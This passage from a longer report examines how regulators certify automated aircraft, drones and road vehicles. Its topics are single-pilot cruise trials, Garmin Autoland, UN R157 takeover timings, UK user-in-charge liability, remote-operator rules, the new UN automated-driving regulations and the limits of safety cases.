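Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the present right-of-way rules, which are based on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast.

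AOPA's argument is stronger. A right-of-way rule works only if whoever has to yield can see the other aircraft, and a pilot has little chance of spotting a small drone in time. The proposal would also make the drone's safety depend on other aircraft having working transmitters, and a glider's transmitter can fail without its pilot knowing.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has written standards on airworthiness, command links and operations for larger drones that cross borders under instrument flight rules. They are written for drones with a licensed remote pilot who can intervene. The standards apply from 26 November 2026, but each country still has to put them into its own law.

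### An airliner with one pilot asleep

European rules require two pilots in every jet airliner. Airbus and Dassault asked for permission to have only one at the controls during cruise, according to AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030*. The other would sleep and return if called. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). EASA commissioned a study to find out whether this arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre combined interviews, a large survey of pilots, reviews of earlier research and two simulator experiments.

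*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The pilot in command left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, the cabin crew called four times about a sick passenger, who got worse, recovered a little and then had a heart attack. Two pilots asked for their colleague after the first call and two after the second. The other five waited until a doctor demanded an immediate diversion. Those who asked early tended to have less work to do alone.

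The second scenario was a double hydraulic failure. Under the procedure, any caution alarm was a reason to call, and most pilots did so at once. Pilots behaved much more consistently with a clear trigger, but someone had to think of that trigger in advance. The pilots asked for criteria to be as unambiguous as possible. In the final report, Rutten and colleagues conclude that detailed criteria "cannot be given" for several kinds of event, including bad weather and suddenly closed airspace, because the right moment to call depends on the flight and the pilot's state.

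People think poorly for a while after waking, an effect known as sleep inertia, so the procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or deciding anything until 15 minutes after the call. Five of the nine broke this rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. They had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they were wide awake and had less reason to obey. Even so, few captains are likely to wait 15 minutes during an emergency without acting. Letting them judge their own fitness would not solve the problem, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate it.

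Pilots flying alone also had no colleague to catch their mistakes. One pilot chose a diversion airport that had already closed, and noticed only when he explained the decision to his returning colleague. Another switched off the autopilot by accident and realised because a second alarm sounded.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer et al., 2025) describes the smaller experiment, in which pilots could actually sleep. Five crews reported to an A320 simulator at three in the morning. In three crews, an airport closure cut the resting pilot's break short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the pilot finished a rest period of two and a half hours, and the fire broke out 40 minutes afterwards. Both groups worked through the fire checklist equally fast, but a comparison of three crews with two could detect only a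 very large difference. One of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, and his colleague dealt with the fire alone. Several of the pilots who had stayed at the controls thought they had briefly nodded off.

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research, but some emergencies allow far less time to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

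A lone pilot may also become incapacitated. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and no monitoring system yet does as well. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American records of pilot incapacitation from the 1980s. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

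EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with present cockpits, equivalent safety for reduced crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not show that reduced crews are dangerous. The manufacturers had promised systems to monitor the pilot but gave the researchers no details, so the researchers could not assess them. EASA now wants such technology proven in a "Smart Cockpit" with two pilots on duty. It had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

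Pilots' organisations welcomed the result but did not consider the matter closed. The international federation IFALPA said it validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. ALPA (2025), the North American pilots' union, expects the pressure for smaller crews to continue. Before the study ended, the European association ECA had objected that longer rests in flight would serve to extend pilots' duty hours. These organisations have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers, but the experiments support their main point, that a pilot flying alone has no second pilot to check for errors.

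*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as members of the study's consultation group. They propose more automation to handle cases where the pilot alone at the controls falls ill. The aircraft would detect the illness, wake the other pilot and keep flying safely in the meantime. The study accepts this as the right requirement but lacks evidence that the equipment can meet it.

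### Software that learns

A smart cockpit would probably use machine learning, which is hard to approve under aviation's usual process for software. Engineers normally trace every piece of code to a written requirement, but a trained neural network has millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

EASA sorts such systems by how they share work with people. At level 1, the system assists a human who decides and acts. Level 2 is human–AI teaming. In cooperation, the simpler form, the system carries out tasks that the human sets and oversees. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. At level 3, the system decides and acts largely by itself, and in the most advanced form a human cannot override it.

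In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment until February 2026. They cover levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned further proposals to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Starting with these levels makes sense because a person at level 2 is still following the work. At level 3, a person may have to return to it without warning, and the evidence on that is much worse.

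The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, is to supply the engineering process. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. It covers models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, so that the version in the aircraft is the one they tested. Much of the evidence concerns the training data, which should be complete and representative for the operational design domain (ODD).

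The data can be complete only for the variables that somebody listed, as with a ship's operational envelope. Run-time assurance can limit the damage from a wrong output if the monitor detects the danger.

### Autoland: the machine takes control

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that the FAA first certified in 2020, switched itself on, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed. Garmin confirmed that this was the first time the system had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

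Autoland is meant for a pilot who can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on runway length, weather, fuel and terrain, and broadcasts its plans over the radio. In Colorado, its automated voice reported an incapacitated pilot, but according to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were fit and chose to leave the system on because the situation was complicated. They could have taken back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

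The announcement was therefore wrong, but it did no harm. The Cruise robotaxi's misjudgement did harm because the right response depended on the diagnosis. When a small aircraft has a pressurisation failure, a sick pilot or a cockpit full of smoke, landing soon at a suitable airport is nearly always right, so Autoland's designers did not have to foresee why someone would need it.

Autoland cannot detect a vehicle on the runway or coordinate with another aircraft on final approach, so it broadcasts where it is going and relies on controllers and other pilots to clear the way.

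## Certifying road vehicles

Road regulators rely on a car's ability to stop, so they require any car that drives itself while its occupants look away to be able to stop without human help. Some of these cars must first request that a person on board take over, while others have nobody on board who could.

### Who has to be ready

Regulators describe the difference using the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, the engineering standards body. As The Star's *UN* (2024) explains, a Level 2 driver has to keep watching the traffic. A Level 3 driver can do something else but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to step in quickly, at least within a limited area, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

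A Level 3 approval has to specify how the car prompts the driver to take over, how long it waits for a response, and how it checks that the driver is awake. A Level 4 approval cannot rely on a driver, so the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself in every situation. Remote staff only help it to continue afterwards.

Suppose a lorry carrying away the wrecked fish-farm ring drops the net across a motorway. If the software recognises the obstacle, a Level 3 car can stop and let its driver steer round it, while a Level 4 car can stop and wait for advice. If the software wrongly classifies the net as a shadow, neither car will alert anyone, and the Level 3 driver may be watching a film and not see the net.

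### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the function to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation in its treaty record.

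The regulation separates planned events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from unplanned ones. An unplanned event is "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The net would therefore count as an unplanned event even if no engineer had thought of nets, but an event that nobody considered likely fits neither definition.

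For a planned event, the car must issue a takeover request early enough that it could stop before the event if the driver didn't respond. For an unplanned event or a fault, it issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request then follows a fixed sequence.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switches off entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
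| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop | 524 m |

The distances assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the upper limit for this manoeuvre. The car may slow down while it waits, which would shorten the distances. On the same assumptions, a request for a motorway exit has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

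The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop, but this minimum is a poor guide to how long a driver needs. Most of the very distracted drivers in UDV's study had switched off the automation by then, but steering can take much longer to become steady. The regulation doesn't need to set a maximum response time because the car stops if the driver is too slow, which works as long as the car can complete the stop. After a severe failure, the car may start stopping at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements.

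The request would not help with an obstacle close ahead. If the sensors detect the net at 200 metres, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, so it has to brake without waiting for the driver. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 130 metres to stop. If gentler braking cannot prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, using its full braking power if necessary.

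The car must also monitor the driver. Unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must treat the driver as unavailable. It then warns the driver and requests a takeover within 15 seconds of the warning. A driver who fell asleep just after a check could be asleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time. It would still be driving itself, so the delay matters only if it meets something it cannot handle.

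A driver can take over after a request by holding the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a better test than a button press, but it doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. The car may also weaken or block a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent collision risk. That could stop a startled driver from swerving into another car, but it could also stop a driver from steering round the net if the software wrongly detects an obstacle beside it.

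Under the regulation, the system "shall recognise all situations" in which it has to return control. No manufacturer can demonstrate this for situations nobody has imagined. In practice, the manufacturer declares the types of situation that trigger a takeover request, and assessors examine the declaration. In conditions that the specific braking and collision rules do not cover, the car must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. For example, no manufacturer lists a flapping net on a lorry, but such a driver might notice one and drop back before anything fell off.

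These timings come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes a later supplement on restarting the system and changing lanes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a proposed further supplement would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the UN's new, broader regulation on automated driving. Manufacturers who chose approval under that regulation might have to justify their waiting time instead of applying the ten-second minimum.

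### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties criminal liability to the takeover. It defines the "user-in-charge" as the person who is in a position to drive but is not driving. While the automation drives, the user-in-charge generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example for speeding, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

After the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until a set transition period ends. The user-in-charge then has a driver's responsibilities again, even if they haven't touched the controls. The Act doesn't specify the period in seconds, so the approval process has to set it for each type of car. The car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

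If the takeover period is 10 seconds and a user needs 12 to understand the traffic, the user would be legally responsible for two seconds before understanding the situation. Approvers therefore have to judge whether the period gives users enough time to understand the traffic.

For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act makes licensed operators responsible for dealing with problems. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

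### When remote staff may only help

The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving matters because a manufacturer could call a car driverless while relying on a remote operator to rescue it. British definitions make this difficult. BSI (2023), the national standards body, counts a person as driving remotely if they monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". An operator watching the road, ready to press a stop button, is therefore driving even if they never press it. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

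*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, and its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. The regulation covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated parking. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the regulation's definition of a remote intervention operator. This operator may carry out an on-board operator's tasks when it is safe but "shall not drive", and the automation continues to control the vehicle.

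An operator can also help decide when a stopped vehicle may move again. Kröger and Brettin report that under the EU rules, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, the operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. If the operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept, the vehicle must provide views of its interior and surroundings. Accepting self-checks alone is risky when the software caused the stop by misreading the scene. A car that stopped with the net caught under it could check its sensors, detect nothing ahead and drive off.

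Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created a "technical supervisor", who approves manoeuvres the vehicle proposes or switches off its automation. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025. California has regulated remote operators of driverless test cars since 2018. The table compares these rules with the EU's.

| Rules | Remote person's role | Time to respond | Qualification | If the connection fails |
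|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type-approval | Helps, but does not drive | No figure | Left to national law | The automation is still driving |
| Germany, technical supervisor | Approves manoeuvres or switches off the automation | Without delay, but no figure | Technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence | The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition |
| Germany, remote driving | Drives | Drives continuously | Driving licence and training | The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition |
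| California, driverless testing (2018 rules) | Monitors the car, talks to passengers and may also drive | No figure | Licence for the type of vehicle, and company training | The car has to cope without a driver |

France also splits the job between an operator, who carries out remote interventions, and a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures (DGITM, 2024). BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a British standard for slow Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, covers monitoring, assistance and remote driving "under very limited conditions".

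None of the rules in the table sets how many vehicles one assistant may look after. They also contain little about where assistants should work, and in early 2026 Waymo was using agents in the Philippines. If a car is safe without help, the regulator can treat staffing as a matter of service quality rather than safety. The San Francisco power cut undermined that reasoning, because cars waiting for answers from assistants added to the congestion.

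California has since set response times for emergencies. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and they have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area that emergency officials have closed. Officials can close an area for a fire, a flood or a burst gas main, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone predicting the emergency. However, it only works if the order reaches the car and the car has a route out.

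### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two parallel texts covering Levels 3 to 5. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, and does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

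Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the formal notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will fail if more than a fifth of them do. In its report, UN News (2026) expected the regulation to take effect about a month later.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the texts cover both features that need a "fallback user" to take over and features that do not. Features that need one must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

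Draft guidance suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for this condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting this so that features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. The correction matters because a Level 4 car has no driver to move it from a bad place.

The draft regulation covers remote support in less detail. According to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft refers to "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, the ability to disable a vehicle's automation from a distance. The vehicle must then prevent reactivation until someone restores authorisation.

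The drafters could not agree on definitions of the other terms. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning, in which the automation asks for support but keeps driving. This would clarify the terms but not specify how quickly the support must arrive.

The forum plans to vote on the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). National rules may go further. China told the forum's working party in January 2026 that its own regulation would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

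The United States has made no such commitment. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, asked for comments on whether the draft was feasible, conflicted with American standards or would hinder innovation. A country that cannot adopt the regulation is expected only to explain why.

### Arguing about hazards nobody has listed

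The new UN rules emphasise a safety case, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and do not set a single pass mark. A safety case is the same kind of argument as a ship's assurance case. Unknown hazards need a different kind of evidence, because nobody can write a claim about each one.

Under ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They then set a validation target, the amount of testing that would show the system meets those criteria. Suppose the criterion for unnecessary hard braking is at most one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of driving without such an injury.

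Engineers can reduce that figure by working backwards from the injury. Hard braking is dangerous mainly when a vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to avoid a collision, and the impact is severe. If A is the acceptable injury rate and these conditions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, each given the ones before it, the acceptable rate of unnecessary hard braking is

R = A / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

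That is once in 10,000 hours, which testers can demonstrate with about 30,000 hours without an occurrence. The calculation applies whether the car brakes for a shadow, a plastic bag or a reflection, so it covers causes that nobody has listed. But engineers have to know what the misbehaviour is and estimate its consequences. They can do this for hard braking because rear-end collisions are common, but they could hardly have done it for a robotaxi pulling over with an undetected person underneath.

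UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework that emphasises evidence-based arguments, including those about fallback performance. The standard lists many topics for manufacturers to address but sets no pass mark for driving ability. It also calls for independent assessment and safety indicators.

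For the car on the motorway, one indicator might come from road crews' records of debris. The company could compare those records with its cars' logs to find objects that the sensors missed.

Auditors examine the company as well as the car. The UN rules require an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles risks throughout the vehicle's life. An auditor might discover that nobody reads the road crews' reports, which would be useful even if neither the auditor nor the company had thought of a particular hazard, such as a net.

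Sandhu and colleagues report that, after approval, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical events, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain (ODD). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a narrower American reporting order that covers certain crashes. A robotaxi that waited ten minutes at a dark traffic light without hitting anything would not appear in crash reports.

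### Can a complete argument have an incomplete list?

Critics worry that an orderly safety case can hide omissions. A list of 500 passed scenarios looks equally convincing whether there are 510 hazardous scenarios on the road or 5,000. Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them, so she would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

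The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lends some support to this objection. In 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had completed a safety case for this type of aircraft not long before. Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40% of its hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The document included the fire hazard, but the analysts had misjudged it. If a hazard is never listed, readers don't have even an open entry to question.

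Defenders of safety cases reply that other approval methods have the same gap. Regulation 157 includes specific tests for cars cutting in and pedestrians crossing, and a manufacturer can pass all of them with software that fails to recognise a net. A safety case can at least list such a gap as an open assumption, which an assessor can challenge and later evidence can disprove. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the system was safe.

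The defenders are right that a fixed test list is no more complete. But their reply depends on evidence from the road reaching someone who can restrict or withdraw the approval, and the UN reporting rules leave some of that evidence out. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place or causes conflicts with other traffic while in it. If the car with the net under it stopped just beyond a blind bend and nobody hit it, the stop could be recorded as a successful fallback.

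The international motoring federation's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. A duty to report every unsafe stop, even if no one was hurt, would be a good candidate for the first round.
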